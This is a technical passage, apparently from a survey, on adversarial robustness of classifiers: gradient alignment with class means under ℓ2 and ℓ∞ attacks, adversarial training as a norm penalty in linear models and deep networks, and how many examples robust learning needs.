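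The theorem compares two worst cases, which may have different mean vectors, so it does not show that the angle shrinks for the mean vector of a particular problem. Ilyas and colleagues comment on this in an appendix. They call the experiment by Kim, Seo and Jeon a special case of their theory, but say its exact finding, that the boundary aligns better with the line between the means, does not hold beyond two dimensions. They give no counterexample.

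In two dimensions, lowering the condition number always reduces the angle, provided the axes of the cloud and the order of their lengths stay the same, but in three dimensions it may not. Suppose a fit changed the variances from (1, 1, 0.01) to (1, 0.1, 0.02). The condition number would fall from 100 to 50, but for μ = (1, 1, 0) the angle would grow from 0 to 39 degrees. Robust training changes the variances in a more orderly way, and the angle shrinks for every mean vector, in any number of dimensions.

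### Every mean vector

The classifier with the lowest robust error under ℓ2 attacks has weights (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, where the ridge term τ grows with the budget. The formula for the cosine still applies, with X now equal to 1/(sᵢ + τ). Adding the same τ to every variance moves the ratios between the values of X closer to 1, which suggests the cosine rises.

A derivative confirms it. As τ grows, X changes at the rate −X², so the logarithm of the cosine changes at the rate

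E[X³]/E[X²] − E[X²]/E[X].

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, applied to X^(1/2) and X^(3/2), gives E[X²]² ≤ E[X]·E[X³], so the rate is nonnegative for every μ. It is zero only if X has the same value in every direction along which the class means differ. This is the condition from Kumano's results under which one rule minimises both clean and robust error. Any increase in the ℓ2 budget therefore turns the gradient closer to the mean direction whenever the two errors conflict. In the running example, a budget of 0.5 reduces the angle from 78 to 27 degrees.

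The robust likelihood fit needs a different argument, because it increases each variance s to s_r by an amount that depends on s. The argument uses only that s_r rises with s and that the ratio s_r/s falls with s. Let X = 1/s, as for the standard classifier, and let Y = c/s_r, where we choose the constant c so that E[Y] = E[X]. Multiplying all the weights by c does not change their direction, so it is enough to show E[Y²] ≤ E[X²].

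The ratio Y/X = cs/s_r rises with s. So Y is smaller than X at low variances and larger at high ones, and the two cross only once. Their sum, X + Y, falls as s rises. Let h be the value of the sum at the crossing. On either side of the crossing, Y − X and X + Y − h have opposite signs, which means that

E[(Y − X)(X + Y − h)] ≤ 0.

Since E[Y − X] = 0, the term with h drops out, and the left-hand side is E[Y²] − E[X²]. This proves that the robust fit never increases the angle. By the same argument, increasing the budget of a robust fit never increases the angle.

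Ilyas and colleagues were therefore too pessimistic about their model in their appendix remark. The pattern Kim, Seo and Jeon observed in two dimensions holds for the Gaussian fit in every dimension.

### The adversary's norm decides

These results depend on measuring the adversary's budget in the ℓ2 norm. For isotropic data with Σ = I and μ = (1, 0.5), the standard weights are (1, 0.5), which point along the class-mean difference. If the adversary instead has an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, soft thresholding gives the best robust weights, (0.6, 0.1), so robustness turns the gradient 17 degrees away from the class-mean difference.

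The robust rule does improve a different kind of alignment, and it does so for any norm. The ratio

wᵀμ / ‖w‖*

is the distance from a class mean to the decision boundary, measured in the adversary's norm. It never falls as the budget grows toward the size of μ. To see why, scale every rule so that its score has variance 1. The best rule for a budget ε then maximises wᵀμ − ε‖w‖*, which is ‖w‖* times the amount by which the distance exceeds ε. Suppose that the best rule for a larger budget had a smaller distance than the best rule for a smaller budget. It could win at the larger budget only by having a larger ‖w‖*. But a smaller budget penalises a large ‖w‖* less, so it would win at the smaller budget as well, which is a contradiction.

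Under ℓ2, the distance is ‖μ‖ times the cosine of the angle between w and μ, so a greater distance means a smaller angle. Under ℓ∞, the distance is wᵀμ/‖w‖₁. In the counterexample, the distance rises from 0.83 to 0.93 even though the angle grows.

The table gives the angle between the weights and the mean direction in the running example, with each rule built for the budget in the first column.

| Budget ε | Best ℓ2 rule | Robust likelihood fit | Best ℓ∞ rule |
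|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78° | 78° | 78° |
| 0.1 | 76° | 67° | 76° |
| 0.2 | 71° | 54° | 71° |
| 0.3 | 54° | 42° | 9° |
| 0.5 | 27° | 27° | 9° |
| 1 | 9° | 13° | 9° |

The best ℓ∞ rule lines up with the mean direction at a budget of about 0.297 and then turns past it. From a budget of 0.3 onward, it stays 9 degrees past that direction.

Networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks also have sparse gradients, in which few pixels have large entries. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, trace this to the dual norm. They study networks with one hidden layer and a training objective closely related to adversarial training. As the data and the network grow and the attack budget shrinks at suitable rates, the trained network approaches the classifier that, among the most accurate ones, has the lowest combined penalty on the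 average dual norm of the gradient and the network's complexity. For ℓ∞ attacks the dual norm is ℓ1, and penalizing it tends to push many gradient entries close to zero. In their experiments, adversarial training also lowered the average ℓ1 norm of the gradient and made saliency maps sparser.

The perturbation budget tends to zero in this theorem, so the penalty only determines which of the equally accurate classifiers is selected. With two Gaussian classes, the most accurate classifier is unique, so the penalty has no effect on the selection in this limit. Sparse weights appear in the Gaussian case instead because the budget is large enough to make some features useless.

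### Comparing a network's gradient with the image

For real images, a single mean direction may not exist. Dogs appear in many poses and places, so the average dog photograph is a blur, and a network's gradient changes from one image to the next. A test on networks therefore needs to compare the gradient with something other than the class-mean difference.

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, use the image itself. For an input x and a score f, they define the alignment as

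|xᵀ∇f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖.

For a linear rule, this measure is |wᵀx|/‖w‖, the ℓ2 distance from x to the decision boundary. At the class mean it equals ‖μ‖ times the cosine of the angle between w and μ, so it agrees with the measure in the Gaussian model.

The identity partly extends to neural networks. In a network with ReLU units (which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise) and no constant terms, doubling the input doubles every score. Etmann and colleagues show that the alignment then equals an estimate of the distance to the boundary, obtained by extrapolating the scores linearly from x. Both the alignment and the estimate use the difference between the predicted class's score and its closest competitor's. Constant terms, which most networks have, add an error that varies between inputs.

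To test the relation, they made networks robust by penalising the size of the loss gradient. They fine-tuned a network for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, at seven strengths of the penalty, and trained 16 networks on handwritten digits. They estimated each network's robustness from 1,000 adversarial examples. On ImageNet, the median alignment rose with the median robustness, whichever attack they used to measure robustness. On the digits, alignment also rose, but eventually levelled off.

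The agreement between alignment and distance to the boundary is partly built into the definition of alignment. If the two are the same in a simplified network, a correlation between them in a real network mainly shows that the simplification is not too crude. Alignment also depends on how the images are encoded. Subtracting a constant from every pixel changes it, even if the network is adjusted to make the same decisions.

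### Gradients and the data manifold

Other researchers compare the gradient with the data manifold, a curved surface in the space of possible pixel values. Realistic images are assumed to lie on this surface. A small step along the manifold changes one realistic image into another, while a step off it adds something that looks like noise. In the Gaussian model, the closest equivalent of a step off the manifold is a step in a low-variance direction.

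*The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022) measured the fraction of the gradient that points along the manifold. Training against ℓ2 attacks raised this fraction on every task in the study, in one comparison from 0.31 for a standard network to 0.68. During training, gradients quickly aligned with the manifold and then drifted away from it as the network fitted the labels more closely. Gradient descent on the running example shows a similar drift, with the angle between the weights and the mean direction growing from zero to about 51 degrees at training time 10 and 77 degrees at time 100.

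Kim, Seo and Jeon instead measured how far adversarial examples lie from the manifold. They trained a generative network to map any image to a nearby realistic one, and used the distance between the two as the measure. On handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10, the adversarial examples of adversarially trained networks lay closer to the manifold than those of standard networks. Stronger attacks during training brought them closer still.

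Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, prove that a gradient lies along the manifold exactly when the network is insensitive to small random noise that points off it. They then argue that robust training favours this kind of network. Along the manifold, a penalty on the gradient conflicts with accuracy because the network must respond to differences between images. Off the manifold there are no data to fit, so the network can become insensitive there without losing accuracy.

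The Gaussian account differs on what happens to accuracy. In the running example, a classifier becomes less accurate when it learns to ignore the low-variance direction. Srinivas and colleagues also prove that the gradient of the most accurate classifier lies on the label-relevant part of the manifold. In the Gaussian model, however, the most accurate rule puts most of its weight on the low-variance direction.

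The two accounts agree about directions that contain no class difference, because Σ⁻¹μ gives these zero weight too. They disagree about directions in which the data vary only slightly and the classes differ slightly. If such directions are common in images, using them makes a standard network more accurate, and making the network robust reduces its accuracy. An experiment by Ilyas and colleagues suggests that they are common. Networks were trained on perturbed, wrongly labelled images, and when the labels were chosen at random, the networks still classified 63.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly.

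### Too much robustness

Srinivas and colleagues also measured how the gradient changes with the strength of robust training. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with several methods, including ℓ2 adversarial training, and compared each gradient with the score estimated by a generative diffusion model. The score is the direction in which the probability of a noisy image increases fastest. They measured visual similarity with a metric that earlier work had found to match human perception well.

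With weak robust training, the similarity rose as robustness increased, peaked at an intermediate level of robustness, and then declined. Up to a point, robust training made the networks less sensitive to noise off the manifold but left their sensitivity along it roughly constant. Beyond that point, sensitivity along the manifold fell too, and accuracy dropped steeply. The similarity also declined in very robust networks trained on small ImageNet images.

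In the Gaussian model the angle to the mean direction never grows with the ℓ2 budget, so it has no such peak. The choice of comparison may explain the difference. Diffusion models estimate the score of images with added noise. Noise of variance σ² changes the covariance of each Gaussian class to Σ + σ²I, and the scores of the two classes then differ by

2(Σ + σ²I)⁻¹μ.

This vector points in the same direction as the weights of the ℓ2-robust rule with τ = σ². In the running example with σ = 0.5, the angle between the best rule's weights and this vector is 50 degrees at a budget of zero and zero at a budget of 0.49. The angle then grows to 27 degrees as the budget approaches the length of μ. Srinivas and colleagues compared gradients with the score for one class, not with the difference between the scores for two classes, so this can be only part of the explanation.

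The same calculation shows why readable gradients can arise without adversarial training. *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2019) found them under randomised smoothing, which averages a network's predictions over noisy copies of the input. For a linear rule, averaging alone would not change the direction of the weights, but training on noisy copies does. The most accurate rule for Gaussian data with added noise of variance σ² has weights (Σ + σ²I)⁻¹μ, so it is also the best rule against an adversary with some ℓ2 budget.

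### From readable gradients back to robustness

Aligned gradients may produce robustness as well as result from it. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested this with a training objective that directly rewards gradients that match human perception. The resulting networks were significantly more robust to attack, and robustness increased with alignment. Adding the objective to existing adversarial training methods improved them too.

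The Gaussian model predicts the same under ℓ2 attacks. In the running example, weights along the mean direction are nearly as robust as the best possible ones at a budget of 0.5. But if μ is not much longer than the budget, even perfect alignment gives little protection. *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020) also found readable gradients in networks trained with small budgets. These networks were about as accurate as standard ones but not very robust.

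A readable gradient might also be a poor description of what the network does. Kim, Seo and Jeon checked this by using the gradient to rank the pixels of CIFAR-10 images by importance. They blanked out the highest-ranked pixels, retrained a network on the altered images and compared its loss of accuracy with the loss from blanking out random pixels. They also repeated the test with the lowest-ranked pixels. In nearly all settings, the rankings became more informative as the attacks used in training became stronger. The networks with the most informative gradients were also the least accurate on unaltered images.

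The gradient of a linear classifier completely describes its rule, whether or not people find it readable. The standard weights (2, 30) correctly show that the classifier relies on the second feature, even though they look odd beside a mean difference of (2, 0.3). For the same reason, Ilyas and colleagues warn that methods that make the saliency maps of standard networks look cleaner hide features the networks use. They argue that as long as a network relies on non-robust features, no explanation of its decisions can be both faithful to the network and meaningful to people.

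## Adversarial training of linear models on limited data

The robust classifiers described so far require the exact μ and Σ, but a learner usually has only examples, which adversarial training can use directly. For a linear model, adversarial training is ordinary training with a modified loss, so we can compare it with other ways of keeping weights small and count how many examples it needs.

### A penalty inside the loss

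Let m = y wᵀx be the margin, the label times the score, and let ℓ(m) be a loss that falls as the margin grows, such as the logistic loss ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ). As in the robust error formula, the worst perturbation within the budget lowers the margin by ε‖w‖*. Since a lower margin always means a higher loss,

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(y wᵀ(x + δ)) = ℓ(y wᵀx − ε‖w‖*).

The inner search is no longer needed, and the training problem is convex if ℓ is. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) proves a version of this result for any convex loss, including losses that do not always fall as the margin grows. In this general case, the adversary's best move is to push the score either up or down by ε‖w‖*.

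The term ε‖w‖* resembles weight decay, which adds (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss with a strength λ that doesn't depend on the data. But ε‖w‖* is inside ℓ, so its effect through each example is scaled by the size of the loss's slope at that example's attacked margin. For the logistic loss, the slope's size is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and 0.0067 at a margin of 5, so an example with an attacked margin of 5 shrinks the weights about 1/75 as strongly as one with an attacked margin of 0.

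*Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2008) connected robustness to penalties of this kind before anyone attacked neural networks with adversarial examples. A support vector machine uses the hinge loss, max(1 − m, 0), and the adversary has a single budget c to divide among all the training examples. If no linear boundary separates the classes, the worst-case total loss is exactly the ordinary total plus c‖w‖*. This is because some example lies on the wrong side of the boundary, where the hinge loss rises by one for each unit of lost margin, so using the whole budget on that example adds c‖w‖*. No other division increases the loss more, because the hinge loss never rises faster.

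If the classes are separable, the adversary may have to use part of its budget before it causes any loss, and the penalised total is only an upper bound. An adversary with a separate budget c for each of n examples could add up to n times as much loss.

### The same directions as weight decay

With unlimited Gaussian data and an ℓ2 budget, we can find the solution by setting the derivative of the average loss to zero. This gives

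bΣw = a(μ − εw/‖w‖),

where a is the average of −ℓ′ and b the average of ℓ″ at the attacked margins. Collecting the terms in w shows that w is proportional to (Σ + cI)⁻¹μ, with c = aε/(b‖w‖). Substituting the solution back into the formula for c cancels a and b and leaves the equation that defines the ridge term τ, so adversarial training recovers the robust Bayes direction.

The same calculation for weight decay without an adversary gives (Σ + cI)⁻¹μ with c = λ/b. The two methods therefore produce the same family of classifiers and differ only in how they set c. For the squared loss ½(1 − m)², b is 1, so c = λ. In the running example, weight decay with λ = 0.256 gives the best classifier against a budget of 0.5. If the second feature's mean shift were 1, the same λ would be far too large and would raise the robust error from almost zero to 0.14%. Adversarial training adjusts c to the data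 automatically, while someone using weight decay has to find the right λ.

The effect of weight decay also depends on the units of the features. Xu and colleagues point out that the common practice of rescaling features to equal variance amounts to assuming an ellipsoidal disturbance rather than a spherical one. In the running example, rescaling makes the data isotropic, so weight decay no longer changes the direction of w, and an ℓ2 attack of size 0.5 on the original features still succeeds 71% of the time for every λ.

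Under ℓ∞ attacks, weight decay can fail to reduce the robust error at all. In the earlier example with 10,000 weak features, all variances are equal, so w stays along the mean direction under weight decay, and the robust error stays at 92% for a budget of 0.06. Adversarial training with that budget penalises the ℓ1 norm instead. Given enough data, it drops the weak features and reaches a robust error of 2.6%.

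### When the model can fit every example

With more features than examples, some linear boundary usually separates the training classes. Let γ be the largest ℓ2 distance that a separating boundary can keep from every training example. If the attack's ℓ2 budget is below γ, some linear classifier gets every training example right even under attack. Scaling up its weights w brings the loss under attack arbitrarily close to zero, so no finite w minimizes it.

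With a vanishing amount of weight decay, adversarial training selects the direction that maximises the smallest value of y wᵀx/‖w‖ − ε over the training examples. Since ε is the same for every direction, subtracting it does not change which direction is best, and adversarial training ends with the same maximum-margin classifier as ordinary training. An ℓ2 budget can change the final direction only if it exceeds γ.

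Ribeiro and colleagues found a similar threshold in regression, where the label y is any real number and the worst-case squared error is

(|y − wᵀx| + ε‖w‖*)².

If there are more features than examples, many weight vectors fit the training data exactly. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that the one with the smallest dual norm solves the adversarial problem if and only if ε is at or below a threshold, which can be computed from the data. A single example with ‖x‖ = 1 and y = 1 shows why. The best w is a multiple of x, say w = ax, and the quantity to minimise is |1 − a| + ε|a|. For ε below 1 the minimum is at a = 1, a perfect fit, and for ε above 1 it is at a = 0. Ridge regression with penalty λ gives a = 1/(1 + λ), which shrinks gradually as λ grows and fits perfectly only when λ is zero. In simulations with 60 examples and 200 features, adversarial training also switched abruptly to a perfect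 fit as ε fell.

Away from this threshold, the two kinds of method often behave alike. On medical records of 442 diabetes patients, ℓ∞ adversarial training gave almost the same coefficients as the lasso. In practice, they differ in how they handle noisy labels. Expanding the worst-case error in adversarial training gives a cross term, 2ε‖w‖*|y − wᵀx|, so noisier labels automatically strengthen the penalty. Ribeiro and colleagues show that, for d features and n examples, an ℓ∞ budget proportional to √(log d / n) gives an error bound like the lasso's. This budget can be set without knowing the noise level, whereas the lasso's penalty has to be scaled by the noise's standard deviation. The best training budget did not always match the attack budget at test time.

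These methods also apply to models that are nonlinear in the input. *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* covers kernel methods, which fit a linear model to transformed features. Under a mild condition on the transformation, a model that is robust to small changes in the transformed features is also robust to small changes in the input. *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (2025) trains kernel models against an adversary, again with regularisation that adapts to the data, and bounds their error at the training inputs.

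Sabanayagam, Tsuchida and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression*, use the worst-case error to define a probability distribution over weight vectors instead of choosing one. Their likelihood is that of the label given the input, so it measures prediction quality, unlike the likelihood in the model of Ilyas and colleagues. They bound the error on new data, with and without attacks. In their experiments, their predictions were more robust than those of ordinary Bayesian regression.

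### Updating the attack during training

In adversarial training, stochastic gradient descent updates the weights after each example, and the worst perturbation changes with them. Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, derives equations that predict the learning curve for two Gaussian classes with general means and covariances, when the number of examples grows in proportion to the number of features.

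For regression on a single Gaussian cloud, Sabelli shows that the adversary's effect is close to that of weight decay with a changing strength. If training converges, it ends at a ridge solution. The strength depends on the ratio of ‖w‖ to the root-mean-square prediction error s. For very small learning steps, setting the derivative of the average loss to zero gives a ridge constant of

c = ε(ε + ks/‖w‖) / (1 + kε‖w‖/s), with k = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80.

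The penalty is stronger when the prediction error is larger. If the labels are an exact linear function w*ᵀx of the input, adversarial training with a small enough perturbation budget still returns w*, even with unlimited data. The largest such budget is k‖w*‖/√(w*ᵀΣ⁻¹w*), where k ≈ 0.80. With Σ = diag(1, 0.01), this budget is 0.80 if the label depends only on the first feature and 0.08 if it depends only on the second.

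The changing penalty complicates the choice of learning rate. In ordinary noiseless regression, some constant rates bring the weights closer to the solution throughout training, but Sabelli proves that no constant rate guarantees this under attack. Choosing each step to lower the attacked loss as much as possible is not ideal either, mainly when the covariance is anisotropic or the current ridge constant differs from the final one.

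A simpler procedure trains a classifier on clean data, perturbs the data once to attack that classifier, and trains a second classifier on the perturbed data. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) analyses this procedure for Gaussian features. A core feature always agrees with the label, while a spurious feature agrees with it only in most of the training data, as when most photographs of water birds have water in the background. With moderately biased data, ℓ∞ perturbations reduced reliance on the spurious feature. With heavily biased data, they reduced it only if the core feature separated its two groups more clearly than the spurious feature did, measured by Mahalanobis distance. In many other cases, the perturbations increased reliance on the spurious feature.

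Wang and colleagues saw the same patterns with full adversarial training on synthetic data, but the two procedures can differ sharply when the attack size exceeds a feature's mean shift. In the running example, an ℓ2 attack of size 0.5 on the standard classifier reverses the second feature's mean shift. A classifier trained on the perturbed data therefore has weights of about (1.97, −19.9) and misclassifies 77% of clean inputs. Full adversarial training avoids this by recomputing the attack as the weights change.

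### Groups of features with different variances

In *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024) study which features a classifier can learn to defend from limited training data. Their inputs come from a single Gaussian, x ~ N(0, Σ), instead of one for each class. The label is the sign of w₀ᵀx, possibly with some noise, where w₀ is a fixed weight vector called the teacher. Their block feature model divides the features into groups. Features in the same group share a variance, a typical size of teacher weight, and an attack strength, which determines how far the adversary can move them.

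The attack strengths form a diagonal matrix A, and the adversary may use any δ with √(δᵀA⁻¹δ) ≤ ε. Tanner and colleagues define usefulness as the average agreement between the label and the teacher's score, and robustness as the same average under the worst attack:

usefulness = E[y w₀ᵀx] / √d,

robustness = usefulness − ε√(w₀ᵀAw₀) / √d.

The paper also applies these measures to one group of features at a time. Suppose that half the features have variance 1 and half have variance 0.01, and that the teacher's weights are ten times as large on the low-variance half. The two halves contribute equally to the score and, without label noise, each has a usefulness of 0.40. If A is the identity and the budget is 0.1, the high-variance half has a robustness of 0.33 and the low-variance half has −0.31. The large weights on the low-variance half make it easy to attack, as in the two-class model.

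The learner minimises the loss on attacked inputs plus a weight-decay penalty. The attack strengths assumed in training form a defence matrix D and may differ from the real adversary's. As the numbers of examples and features grow in proportion, the clean and robust errors converge to values that Tanner and colleagues compute from a system of eight equations. They split the robust error into the clean error and a boundary error, which is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but the adversary can make it misclassify. Simulations with 1,000 features already agree well with the theory.

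When examples greatly outnumber features, their equations imply a simple rule. A group with variance s and defence strength D keeps a fraction of the teacher's weight proportional to

1 / (1 + kD/s),

where k is now a constant shared by all groups. If there is only one group, every weight shrinks by the same factor and the direction of w does not change. Tanner and colleagues prove that adversarial training then brings no benefit in this limit, and that with n examples its effect on either error is at most of order d/n.

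When two groups were equally useful, shifting the learner's defence toward the low-variance group raised the clean error and lowered the boundary error, so their sum, the robust error, could rise or fall. According to a proposition in the paper, such a shift always lowers the robust error when the attack is weak enough. This cannot be right as printed, because the boundary error vanishes as the attack budget shrinks, so the robust error must follow the clean error, which the shift raises.

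Uniform defence, which uses the same D for every feature, did well because the fraction of each weight kept depends on D/s. An equal D therefore shrinks the weights on low-variance features most, as the ridge term does in the two-class model. On CIFAR-10 and a collection of clothing pictures, uniform defence and defence in inverse proportion to the variance were both effective.

The learner can be defended against attacks along directions orthogonal to the teacher without losing accuracy. The ideal weight in those directions is zero, so any weight the learner gives them comes from sampling error, and the defence removes it. When both attack and defence concentrated on such directions, a large enough training budget brought the boundary error to zero without reducing accuracy. Along the teacher's direction, defence conflicts with accuracy, so the budget has to be tuned.

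In this model, weight decay cannot fully replace adversarial training on finite data, even with isotropic inputs. Tanner and colleagues chose the weight decay that minimised the clean error at each sample size, and the error still depended on the adversary's budget during training. For small budgets, the adversary's effect is approximately a penalty on both ‖w‖ and ‖w‖², with coefficients that depend on the training margins, so the adversary also changes how much each example counts.

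When a teacher model determines the labels, perturbing an input may change its correct label as well as the classifier's prediction. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) derives separate error formulas for attacks that leave the correct label unchanged, covering both ordinary and robust training on Gaussian inputs.

### How many examples robustness needs

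Two Gaussian classes can be learnable from very few examples but need many more to be learned robustly. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves this for isotropic classes in which μ has length √d and each feature has a standard deviation σ of order d^(1/4). One example, multiplied by its label and used as the weight vector, is then enough for a clean error below 1%. For robustness to ℓ∞ perturbations of size up to ε, where ε does not shrink with d, averaging about ε²√d examples is enough.

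Robust classification needs more data than clean classification because the learned weights are noisy. The average of n labelled examples is μ plus noise of size σ/√n in every feature. This noise mostly averages out of the score, but it increases the ℓ1 norm of the weights, which determines the adversary's effect. Take 10,000 features, each with a mean shift of 1 and a standard deviation of 5. A classifier built from one example errs on about 0.004% of clean inputs, but on about half of all inputs under an ℓ∞ attack of size 0.25. With two examples the robust error is about 7%, and with four it is about 0.03%. With 100 million features and a standard deviation of 50, one example would still be enough for clean data, but robustness would take more than a hundred.

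Schmidt and colleagues also prove that no learning method can do much better. They draw the entries of μ at random from a standard normal distribution. With few examples, the best estimate of each entry is of order √n/σ, and the largest of the d estimates is about √(2 ln d) times that. If the largest is below ε, the adversary can subtract the entire estimate of μ from every input of class +1 and add it to every input of class −1. The remaining difference between the classes is independent of the training data, so the learner can only guess. This happens when n is below a constant times ε²√d / log d.

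The bound depends on the Gaussian noise. In a similar model whose features are all +1 or −1, linear classifiers still need many more examples to be robust, but rounding each input feature to +1 or −1 first removes the need for extra examples. Handwritten digits are nearly black and white, and adding a rounding step to a network greatly reduced the number of training digits it needed to be robust. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network fitted the training images even under attack but classified only 47% of attacked test images correctly.

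Dan and colleagues allow any covariance and any norm, and measure how fast the robust error approaches its minimum. Their learner estimates μ and Σ from the data, computes the adversary's best shift for those estimates, and uses the resulting robust classifier. If r is the adversarial signal-to-noise ratio, the Mahalanobis distance between the class centres that remains after the attack, the excess robust error is at most of order

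exp(−r²/8) · r · d/n.

Errors in estimating μ and Σ are of order √(d/n), and near the best weights the robust error grows with the square of these errors, which gives the factor d/n. The exponential factor is the density of the score at the decision boundary, up to a constant. Dan and colleagues also prove a lower bound that holds for every learning method and matches this rate, apart from lower-order terms in the exponent. For every clean problem with separation r, they construct a robust problem that is at least as hard, so the known lower bound for clean data also applies to robust classification.

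Requiring robustness therefore increases the exponential by lowering r. In the running example, an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 lowers r from 7.2 to 3.2 and raises the exponential from 0.0015 to 0.28, a factor of nearly 190. For isotropic data under ℓ2 attacks, the exponential grows by a factor of roughly exp(ε‖μ‖) when ε is small. With a mean of length 10, the factor is about 2.7 for a budget of 0.1 and about 13,000 for a budget of 1.

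These results are consistent with those of Schmidt and colleagues, whose bound concerns far fewer examples than features. The bound of Dan and colleagues describes what happens as the number of examples n grows with the number of features d fixed. In that case, the average used by Schmidt and colleagues can fall short because it converges to the mean direction even when the robust classifier points in a different direction. In one of Dan and colleagues' settings, with 50 isotropic features and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, the first feature has a mean shift of 1.1 and the others have shifts of 0.1. The averaging classifier's robust error stays near 19.9% however many examples it is trained on, while the best possible is 15.9%.

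More data can also widen the difference in clean performance between robust and standard classifiers. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, prove this for independent Gaussian features under ℓ∞ attacks, using the loss −y wᵀx and a limit on the size of each weight. The robust classifier drops every feature whose estimated mean shift is below ε. If all the true shifts are above ε, the gap first grows with n and eventually shrinks to zero. If they are all below ε, the gap only grows, because more data makes the learner more certain to drop features that help on clean inputs. (Chen and colleagues put the limit of the gap at twice its correct value, which would require the robust classifier to give these features negative weights instead of zero.)

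## Adversarial training as a norm penalty in deep networks

An attack on a linear classifier lowers every margin by ε‖w‖*, so adversarial training acts as a penalty on the size of w. A deep network has no single w to penalise, because its sensitivity to small changes varies with the input. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, prove a similar result at each training example if the network is linear within the adversary's budget.

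### A different linear map at each input

A network that distinguishes K classes turns an input x into K numbers called logits and predicts the class with the largest one. Its Jacobian J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of the logits f(x) with respect to the input. Each row is the input gradient of one logit. For a small change δ,

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + J(x)δ.

In a ReLU network, once we know which hidden units are active (have a positive input), the rest is matrix multiplication:

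J(x) = W_L Φ_{L−1} W_{L−1} ⋯ Φ₁ W₁.

Here the W matrices contain the weights of the L layers, and each Φ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every active unit and a 0 for every inactive unit. The patterns of active units divide the input space into cells, though a linear classifier has only one. Within a cell, the Jacobian is constant and the approximation above is exact. Crossing into another cell switches at least one unit, which usually changes the Jacobian.

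The operator norm of J is the furthest that an input change of size 1 can move the logits:

‖J‖_{p,q} = max over ‖v‖_p ≤ 1 of ‖Jv‖_q,

with the ℓp norm for the input and the ℓq norm for the logits. If both are ℓ2, this is the spectral norm, the largest singular value of J. If the network has a single linear output wᵀx, the operator norm is the dual norm ‖w‖*.

### How an attack finds the most amplified direction

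Take a network with two inputs and the logits

z₁ = 10x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = 10x₁ − x₂.

A step of length 1 along the first input moves the logits by (10, 10), a distance of 14.1. The same step along the second input moves them by (1, −1), a distance of 1.4. Power iteration, a standard algorithm, finds the more amplified direction. It starts with a random direction v, multiplies it by J and then by the transpose Jᵀ, rescales it to length 1, and repeats. In this example, each round multiplies the first component of v by 200 and the second by 2 before rescaling. If v starts at 45 degrees to the first axis, one round brings it within 0.6 degrees of that axis.

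A projected-gradient attack performs nearly the same steps. Running the network forward on the perturbed input shows how far the logits have moved, which gives Jv. Backpropagation multiplies by Jᵀ and returns the input direction that would move them further. The attack then steps in that direction and pulls the input back into the budget. Roth and colleagues prove that the two procedures coincide under three conditions:

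- all perturbations within the budget stay in the cell of x, so the Jacobian does not change;
- the attack maximises the distance ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖_q that the logits move;
- the step size tends to infinity, so each new perturbation depends only on the latest gradient.

They cover the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms for both input and logits. If training adds λ times the distance found by the attack to the clean loss L, the objective becomes

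E[ L(f(x), y) + λε‖J(x)‖_{p,q} ].

In the linear case, the penalty appeared inside the loss and had little effect on examples that the classifier got right by a wide margin. Here it is outside the loss, so it applies with the same strength λε to every example.

The theorem equates two search procedures, neither of which is certain to find the true maximum. Computing the operator norm is NP-hard with an ℓ∞ budget and ℓ2 distance between logits, and the search can fail even when the norm is easy to compute. Tsyganov, Frolov and colleagues (2025), in *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation*, give the example J = diag(2, 1) with an ℓ2 budget and ℓ∞ distance between logits. The operator norm is 2, but the iteration converges to 1 with probability 0.295, the chance that the random starting direction moves the second logit more than the first. Under the theorem's conditions,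 the attack would converge to the same suboptimal solution.

### Moving the logits without changing the decision

The second condition separates the theorem from ordinary adversarial training. In the two-logit example, the most amplified direction raises both logits equally, which never changes the predicted class. The decision depends only on z₁ − z₂ = 2x₂, so an adversary seeking a wrong label changes x₂, while the penalty at first reduces only the dependence on x₁. The likelihood loss of Ilyas and colleagues has a similar flaw because it also counts input changes that cannot affect the decision.

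Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, avoids this problem. Its gradient with respect to the logits is the vector of predicted probabilities minus the one-hot vector for the correct class. The entries of this gradient sum to zero, so raising all logits equally has no effect on the loss. With two classes, the gradient always points along (1, −1) or its opposite, so within a cell a single gradient step finds the worst perturbation exactly, as it does for a linear classifier. With more classes, its direction can change with the probabilities, and further steps may help.

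Roth and colleagues discuss cross-entropy but do not prove the equivalence for it. Their experiments use cross-entropy for the attacks, and so test whether the result holds approximately outside its assumptions.

### Penalties at the data and penalties everywhere

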